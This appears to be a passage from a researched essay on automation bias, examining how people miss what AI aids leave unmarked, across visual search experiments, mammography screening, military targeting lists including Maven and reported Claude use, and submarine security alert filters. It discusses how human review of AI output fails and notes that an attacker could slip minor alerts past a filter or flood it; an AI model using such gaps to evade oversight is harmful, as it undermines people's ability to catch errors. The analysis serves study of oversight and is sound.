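P₁ and P₂ are the miss rates on the two showings, and P₁₂ is the share of targets missed both times. If P₁₂ is 10% in this example, d is about 9%, and the person misses 12.5% of the remaining targets at random.

When all the letters were clear, nearly all misses were random. With faint letters, some misses were random and others repeated, and the boxes reduced the repeated misses but had no significant effect on the random ones. The boxes also slowed people down by about 0.4 seconds when there was a target and 1.2 seconds when there was not. Two other ways of moving attention, a dot that jumped to random places and a square window that spiralled over the display, did not reduce misses. Neither depended on where the letters were.

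Li, Wolfe and Hulleman (2025) repeated the test with an eye tracker and 20 students in a follow-up also called *Errors in visual search*. The boxes reduced misses only for the faintest targets, mostly by drawing people's eyes to places they would otherwise have skipped. Drew and colleagues found the opposite with selective marks.

The difference arises because software that marks only likely targets gives searchers some reason to skip unmarked places, which are less likely to hold one. If every letter has a box, the boxes provide no evidence about which letter is the T, so the searcher still has to check them all and the boxes save no work.

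How well this would carry over to medicine is uncertain. In each study, half the displays contained a target, so neither study tested rare targets. Mammograms also have no separate items to box, so software would have to mark every patch of tissue that might deserve a look. A radiologist who saw dozens of marks on each image might soon ignore them.

### An aid that was right about 85% of bags

Some airport software classifies a bag as a whole. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, tested such an aid on 45 novices, who looked for a gun or a knife in X-ray images of luggage. The aid signalled red for a threat and green for no threat. Participants glimpsed the whole image, then uncovered it piece by piece with a mouse, so the researchers could measure how much of it each person searched. Participants had five or ten seconds per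 bag.

In each set of 60 bags, half of which held a weapon, the aid gave eight false alarms and missed one weapon. Its accuracy was 85%, which the researchers say is similar to that of airport systems. People judged 86.3% of the bags correctly with the aid and 88.3% without it. The published averages imply that they found about 90% of the weapons either way, but wrongly stopped 17% of the harmless bags with the aid and 13% without it.

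The aid was slightly less accurate than the people using it, so its failure to help is not surprising. But it was much better than they were at catching weapons. Anyone who stopped every bag with a red signal would have caught 29 of the 30 weapons, so people must have overruled some correct alarms or run out of time. Those with five seconds per bag had the most to gain from the aid, since they were worse than it was at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones, but they relied on it no more than the others did.

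With the aid, people also searched less of each weapon-free bag before clearing it. This is worrying, but each person was shown only two weapons that the aid had missed, so the experiment cannot show whether searching less made people miss more of them.

### The Swedish mammography trial

All of these experiments used people without professional training. The best evidence from practice comes from a trial in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with or without AI support. In the group without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, software called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined how many radiologists read it and whether it had marks.

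*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reported results by score for about the first 40,000 women in the AI group.

| Risk score | Women | Radiologists | Marks available | Cancers found | Cancers found per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | One | No | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | One | Yes | 30 | 4.7 |
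| 10 | 2,875 | Two | Yes | 208 | 72 |

The software also flagged roughly the top 1% of mammograms as extra high risk. Radiologists had instructions to recall these women for more tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They recalled only 39%, so they were not simply following the software.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the number of cancers found in the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that were detected before the next screening or within two years.

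| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost no extra false alarms. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more.

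Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the rates imply that only about 11 fewer interval cancers came to light afterwards (82 with AI and 93 without). Chance may account for some of this gap. If chance doesn't explain it, most of the extra cancers would not have surfaced within two years, and the share found at screening rose mainly because AI helped to find slower-growing or earlier cancers. Finding those can save lives, but it can also lead to treatment of growths that would never have done harm. Hernström and colleagues found that most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Radiologists with AI also found no more low-grade ductal carcinoma in situ (growths confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous), which is encouraging. Among invasive cancers, though, the largest increase was in the lowest grade (100 compared with 67).

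### Cancers the software did not mark

A net gain like this could occur even if radiologists missed more of the unmarked cancers. Suppose the software would mark 90 of every 100 cancers, and radiologists working without it find 74% of both those 90 and the other 10. With the software, they find 85% of the marked cancers but only 40% of the unmarked ones. Their total rises from 74 to 80.5 in every 100 (76.5 marked and 4 unmarked), even though their detection of unmarked cancers falls by almost half.

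The trial did not measure whether anything like this happened. That would have required comparing how often radiologists in the two groups found cancers that the software left unmarked. The researchers did not run the software on the mammograms in the group without AI, so nobody knows which of those cancers it would have marked. Because false alarms had not increased, Lång and colleagues concluded that the software did not seem to cause harmful automation bias. The lack of an increase is evidence about commission errors (following wrong marks), but only weak evidence about omission errors (overlooking unmarked cancers).

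The interval cancer figures include both marked and unmarked cancers that were missed, so they make a large overall increase in misses unlikely. But misses of unmarked cancers could still have risen if misses of marked cancers fell by more.

One faint sign of such a loss is that radiologists found fewer invasive lobular cancers with AI (31) than without it (40), though they found more of nearly every other type. Lobular cancers can be hard to see on a mammogram, but the difference could easily be due to chance. A Spanish study also found fewer of them with AI, but its numbers were also small. Hernström and colleagues wondered whether the software gives lobular cancers low scores, but an earlier study did not support this.

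The trial also changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much the marks contributed. Radiologists in the AI group saw risk scores as well as marks, and most mammograms had one reader instead of two. The researchers expected the scores to influence the radiologists, and hoped they would raise fewer false alarms when they knew cancer was unlikely and miss fewer cancers when they knew it was likely. In effect, the researchers were trying to use the low-prevalence effect. The risk of missing a cancer is greatest for scores of 1 to 7, where a lone radiologist found one cancer in about 5,000 mammograms, far below the one in a hundred at which Wolfe's participants missed 30% of targets.

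Lång and colleagues planned to store the trial's mammograms so that researchers could analyse them again with newer software. Running the original software on the mammograms from the group screened without AI would do much to answer the question.

### Reading before seeing the marks

If marks cut a search short, radiologists could search the image before seeing the marks. In the Swedish trial, radiologists read each mammogram before turning the marks on. Kunar reported in 2022 that US regulators required the same order.

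Kunar compared the two orders with 20 students and the 1,000 mammograms described above. The students missed 29% of cancers when they saw the marks from the start and 21% when they saw them only after giving a first answer. False alarms did not differ significantly. The benefit came from the mammograms with a mark in the wrong place. When an image showed a cancer but had no mark, the order made no significant difference. When the mark was correct, students missed slightly more cancers if they saw it later (11% instead of 6%), perhaps because they were reluctant to change their first answer.

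Even the benefit for misplaced marks is doubtful. The students only had to say whether there was a cancer, not where it was. Someone who missed the cancer, saw a mark on healthy tissue and changed the answer to yes would have got credit for finding it. The second answers took about half a second on average, which is too short for much of a new search. But if the students had become more willing to believe wrong marks, they should also have raised more false alarms on healthy mammograms, and they did not.

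Another objection is that people may search less carefully if they know that marks will follow. Du-Crow and colleagues found some evidence of this, as people who expected marks looked at less of the image on their first search than people who would get none. Kunar thinks the lower miss rate answers the objection, but both of Kunar's groups saw marks, so the experiment cannot show whether either order is better than having no marks. There is also little evidence from professionals. According to *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, few studies have measured how displaying marks affects where radiologists look.

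In another of Kunar's experiments, students could choose whether to see the marks and asked for them on only 34% of images. They missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% when the marks appeared automatically, but their false alarm rate was lower, at 17% compared with 30%.

How a second human reader can help depends on whether the two work together or separately. In earlier research by Kunar and colleagues, pairs who read a mammogram together became better at telling cancers from healthy tissue. When two people read it separately, their combined criterion for reporting cancer was less strict. The Swedish programme falls between the two, because the second radiologist can see the first one's assessment.

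People also have a poor memory for where they have already searched. In *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* (2017), Drew and Williams used an eye tracker to show them. Stricter methods have worked better but take much longer. In one experiment that Li and colleagues review, people missed fewer targets when they had to answer yes or no for each type of target on a checklist. Military analysts used to divide large aerial photographs into a grid and tick off each square as they searched it.

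Even if radiologists read a mammogram before seeing the computer's marks, the risk score can still influence them, since the Swedish radiologists could see it before they looked at the mammogram. A clinic could hide the scores and mix all the mammograms in one list for the first reading, and still use the software to decide which ones get a second reading. The first reader would then expect about six cancers in every thousand mammograms instead of one in five thousand. The Swedish trial did not test this arrangement, which would lose whatever benefit comes from alerting the first reader to high-risk cases.

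## Military staff and security analysts who work from ranked lists

Military targeting teams and computer security analysts receive far more material than they can read, so software ranks it and picks out the items that seem most important. Nobody may ever look at an item that falls below the cut-off. By contrast, in the Swedish mammography trial, software determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, but at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

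### How an item drops off the list

Systems differ, but a typical one turns many feeds into a short list in six steps:

1. Software detects possible objects or events in each feed, such as vehicles in drone video or a phone number in intercepted calls.
2. It merges detections that seem to concern the same thing and links them to existing records.
3. It scores each item by how likely it is to matter.
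4. It discards items that score below a threshold.
5. It ranks the rest by score.
6. It displays the top of the ranking, usually with a short summary of each item.

Suppose an area contains 50 mobile missile launchers and 5,000 harmless trucks, and an analyst has time to check 20 items. The sensors cover 40 of the launchers. The software detects 36 of those, but confuses two with other vehicles when it merges the feeds. It scores the remaining 34 along with all the trucks. Its sensitivity (d′) is 2, so the average launcher scores two standard deviations above the average truck. It discards everything that scores below the average launcher, then displays the top 20.

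| Stage | Launchers left | Trucks left |
|---|---|---|
| In the area | 50 | 5,000 |
| On a feed | 40 | 5,000 |
| Detected | 36 | 5,000 |
| Merged correctly | 34 | 5,000 |
| Above the threshold | 17 | 114 |
| In the top 20 | 7 | 13 |

The last row follows from the two bell curves of scores. An item has to score about 2.8 standard deviations above the average truck to reach the top 20, and 21% of the 34 launchers and 0.26% of the trucks score that high.

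The list still helps a great deal, because an analyst who picked 20 of these vehicles at random would usually find no launchers. But an analyst who judged every item on the list correctly would confirm seven launchers, reject 13 trucks and never learn about the other 43 launchers.

Extending the list to 40 places would not help much, because the next 20 places contain about three launchers and 17 trucks. An item's place also depends on the other items being ranked. If the number of trucks doubled, the average number of launchers in the top 20 would fall from 7.2 to 5.6, even though no launcher's score had changed.

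### Maven and the war with Iran

The Pentagon's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* says staff plan strikes by clicking and dragging in a single program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that 20 people in an Army corps used Maven to match an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000.

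The United States used Maven heavily in its air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that, according to senior officials, Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose weapons. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to a Washington Post report cited in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026). Accounts differ on the role of Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest.

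A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but people may have had longer to check each one because many can work in parallel and officials had been preparing possible targets in Iran for years. However, Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* also mentions reports that officials added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war. Checking 1,000 targets for just one hour each would take 42 people working around the clock for a day.

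On the first day, missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), while Klare puts the number at over 170, mostly students. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall separated the two sometime between 2013 and 2016, Air Force Times reports.

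In this case the site was on the target list, but without the information that it was a school. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but other staff missed the analyst's note and the military's computer systems did not share data, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised by The Decoder. In the Uruzgan strike, too, a correct observation did not reach the people who needed it.

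CNN's sources described a different failure. They said the targeting platform repeatedly displayed warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Both accounts could be true, but they call for different remedies. Linking the databases might have brought up the analyst's note, but it would not have made anyone act on a warning already on the screen.

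It is not yet clear how much the AI contributed. Semafor's sources blame people, and Semafor notes that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site. According to Erfan (2026) in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, Bloomberg also reported that an unreleased Pentagon review listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with old imagery and staff cuts. These accounts could both be right, because reviewers who check a recommendation against the same outdated records that produced it will probably approve it, however careful they are.

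US Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Software that compares old and new satellite images could well have helped in Minab, where the newer images showed extra walls and a separate entrance. Such software would not help if hurried staff could dismiss its warnings too.

### The worry that staff defer to the list

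Israel's use of AI in Gaza has raised the same concern. RUSI's *Israel’s Targeting AI* explains that the country's air force used to run out of known targets within weeks of a war starting, so in 2019 the government announced a directorate to build a bank of targets in advance. An investigation by +972 Magazine, summarized in Responsible Statecraft's *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians*, reported that the military later used an AI-driven list to select over 30,000 targets with minimal human input, despite a 10% false positive rate. If that rate means that one listed person in ten was not a militant, the list included about 3,000 such people.

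The Israeli military says highly trained people make targeting decisions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of reviewers having only seconds per target were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, staff who approved doubtful targets may have been following a policy rather than trusting the system too much, and training them would not correct a threshold their commanders had set too low.

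A list can also change a war even when every item on it is correct. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, imagines people who find 100 lawful targets in a year and software that finds 50 in a day, or about 18,000 in a year. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and armed forces have left many alone partly because they could not find or process them all. Shereshevsky worries that software will remove this restraint. The argument is theoretical, as Shereshevsky says, and it is unclear whether armies without such software would hold back.

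### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested whether military staff defer to AI. They built a replica of a targeting system in military use and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants decided whether to approve strikes based on information from either the AI system or human intelligence officers.

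Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from officers, especially when the expected harm to civilians was high. This suggests algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a system's output more often than its accuracy warrants. According to Shereshevsky, giving participants more detailed information eliminated the difference. The study's abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*, states only that explanations reduced the aversion.

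The result is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically trust a computer more than a colleague, but it doesn't show that they trust the computer too little. If 40% of the strikes proposed by each source deserved approval, and people approved 60% of the AI's proposals and 70% of the officers', they would be more sceptical of the AI than of the officers but still approve far too many of its proposals. Likewise, an explanation that makes people approve more strikes is an improvement only if the extra strikes are justified.

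People who approve targets all day under pressure to keep up may also behave differently from people in an experiment. Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limits.

Other research suggests that expertise affects how much people rely on algorithms. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that lay people generally followed advice more when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. This preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* lists several possible reasons people resist algorithms, including a belief that experts know things an algorithm does not and a tendency to forgive human errors more readily.

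Rejecting a system's correct output can be as dangerous as trusting a wrong one. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues used a task with correct answers, so they could measure whether people were right to follow advice. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. Everyone in the comparison group was 25 or younger and had attended university.

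Participants had to tell from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds they then got advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right about half the time. The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to work out the answer themselves.

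| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 45.1% | 44.4% |

Kahn and colleagues call the second row automation bias and the third row algorithm aversion. They conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias than the public, and that both groups reject good advice much more often than they accept bad advice.

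The evidence supports the first conclusion fairly well. The percentages in the second row are low partly because they seem to be based on all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues also analyzed only the rounds with wrong advice, adjusting for practice scores, sex, age and views of AI. They estimated that the public followed the wrong advice 18.2% of the time and cadets 8.3%.

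The second conclusion is doubtful. The 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, and about 44% of these, or 519 rounds, had AI advice. The cadets' percentages are based on 516 rounds, so they appear to include rounds in which a cadet had already agreed with the AI. If the AI was right in half of the rounds, the 44.4% figure means that cadets kept their answer in almost nine out of ten of the rounds where it was right. Given how well they had done in practice, most had probably already given the right answer and had nothing to change, so the true rate of algorithm aversion could be much lower.

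Cadets also switched answers more often when told that the AI or analyst advising them had undergone extensive testing (8.5% of the time) than when told that testing was still under way (4.6%). For the public, the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%. The cadets' response was sensible given what they were told, but the advisers described as better tested were no more accurate in the experiment. A misleading description of a real system could therefore cause cadets to misjudge its advice.

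Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) overstates the evidence. Nobody assigned people at random to West Point's training, and the cadets differed from the public in other ways, including having had three more years to get used to AI. Michael Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

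### Items that nobody listed

In both experiments, participants judged something the system had already shown them. This design can reveal commission errors but not omission errors, because it does not test whether people would look for a target the system had left out. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their study, where participants could not correct an answer without first getting advice.

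An analyst who distrusts a ranked list can still miss what it leaves out. In Joachim Meyer's terms, the analyst can have low compliance, rejecting much of what the system recommends, but high reliance, assuming that nothing important is missing. If the list shows seven of 50 launchers and the analyst wrongly rejects two of the seven, 45 launchers go unreported instead of 43.

The closest evidence comes from other kinds of work. Pilots who got a poor suggested flight plan looked for alternatives, but the students in Skitka's study overlooked many of the events that their computer aid failed to report. The problem could be worse for targeting staff, because the students only had to glance at gauges on the same screen, whereas an analyst might have to open a different feed and search thousands of vehicles.

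A direct test would give two groups the same raw feeds and the same amount of time, but give only one group a ranked list. The researchers would plant targets in the feeds, make sure the software left some off the list, and count how many listed and unlisted targets each group found. The group with the list would probably find more targets in total but fewer of the unlisted ones, just as the gunners with perfect cues found more armed men and fewer civilians. The researchers could then compare the sizes of the two effects to judge whether the list was worth having.

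It would be best to run such a test in a realistic simulation. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices* describes simulations of decisions about lethal force, in which researchers watched what people did instead of relying on surveys. The findings suggest that people may sometimes not consider an AI tool's data at all.

### Hiding alerts from busy analysts

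Computer security teams also face lists that are too long. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a security company's figures: teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day, cannot deal with 67% of them, and report that 83% are false. By those figures, about 760 alerts a day are genuine. Analysts who chose which alerts to handle at random would miss about 510 of these, so even a moderately accurate filter could help a lot.

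Conklin and colleagues propose a filter for security alerts on submarines. The sailor who would watch the security display also tracks nearby ships and helps plan the use of weapons. The display covers nearly a thousand devices, and its alerts range from hidden malicious software to outdated printer firmware. Some alerts concern faults the crew cannot fix at sea, and others never clear because of how the system was installed. Sailors reasonably learn to ignore the display, but they can then miss a real intrusion.

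The proposed system would use data the submarine already records, without body sensors, to estimate how busy the sailor is. More than 15 nearby vessels, or three or more manoeuvres in an hour, would count as a high load. The system would separately estimate exposure to attack, which rises when the submarine is communicating with the outside world. It would hide low-value alerts while the submarine is escaping a torpedo with no outside connection, and show more alerts during a routine communications period, when the sailor has time and an attack is more likely.

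The system could handle each alert automatically, prompt the sailor to check the riskiest step in the AI's reasoning, prompt a review of the whole chain, or send the alert to experts ashore if the submarine can communicate. It would keep every hidden alert for a later audit. It would force the sailor to review some alerts at intervals, to discourage blind trust in the filter.

Having software hide alerts seems better than leaving sailors to ignore them by habit, because an audit can examine what the software hid but not what a tired person skimmed past. But if an attacker moves slowly and sets off only minor alerts, the filter could hide each one. Conklin and colleagues note that overloaded people already fail to connect such alerts. An attacker might also flood the display to make the sailor seem busy. The proposal warns that attackers could influence the volume of alerts, yet it lists that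 volume among the data for estimating the sailor's capacity.

Conklin and colleagues have not tested the system. They describe their main claim, that a submarine's data can predict how well its crew reviews alerts, as a hypothesis.

### Forced reviews and reliance drills

Forced reviews are better for measuring a filter than for catching what it misses. Suppose a filter hides 1,000 alerts a day, ten of them genuine, and an analyst must review 20 of the hidden alerts, chosen at random. The chance that a day's sample contains at least one genuine alert is 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰). Over 30 days, that chance rises to more than 99%, so the analyst would almost certainly learn that the filter hides real attacks, but would see only about 2% of them.

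If the analyst reviewed 600 hidden alerts in a month and found no genuine ones, the true share of genuine alerts could still plausibly be as high as 0.5%, or five a day.

Which items to sample depends on the purpose. In the launcher example, reviewing the 20 items just below the cut-off would turn up about three launchers. Reviewing 20 random items from everything off the list would turn up a launcher only about one time in ten. However, random sampling is more likely to reveal a new kind of launcher that the software scores very low. Neither method would find the 16 launchers that never reached the scoring step or that the software confused with other vehicles. To find those, somebody has to go back to the raw feeds or get information from another source.

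Managers could also run drills to test how much staff rely on the list. During an exercise, they could secretly remove a known target and see whether anyone finds it, or add a false one and see whether anyone rejects it. These drills are a proposal for targeting staff, but in other monitoring tasks, inserted test signals and short spells of manual work have helped people notice more.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that regular use of AI wears down the skills people need to supervise it. They recommend deliberate pauses that make people think, staff rotation, and practice that preserves expertise. These proposals are sensible, but rotation is of limited use here because a new analyst who works from the same list still can't see what it leaves out.

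Drills would need to include targets missing from the list as well as false ones on it. False targets are easier to add, but training about automation bias reduced only commission errors (following wrong advice) among the students Skitka studied. Staff who practise only on false targets may get better at questioning the list but no better at finding what it omits.
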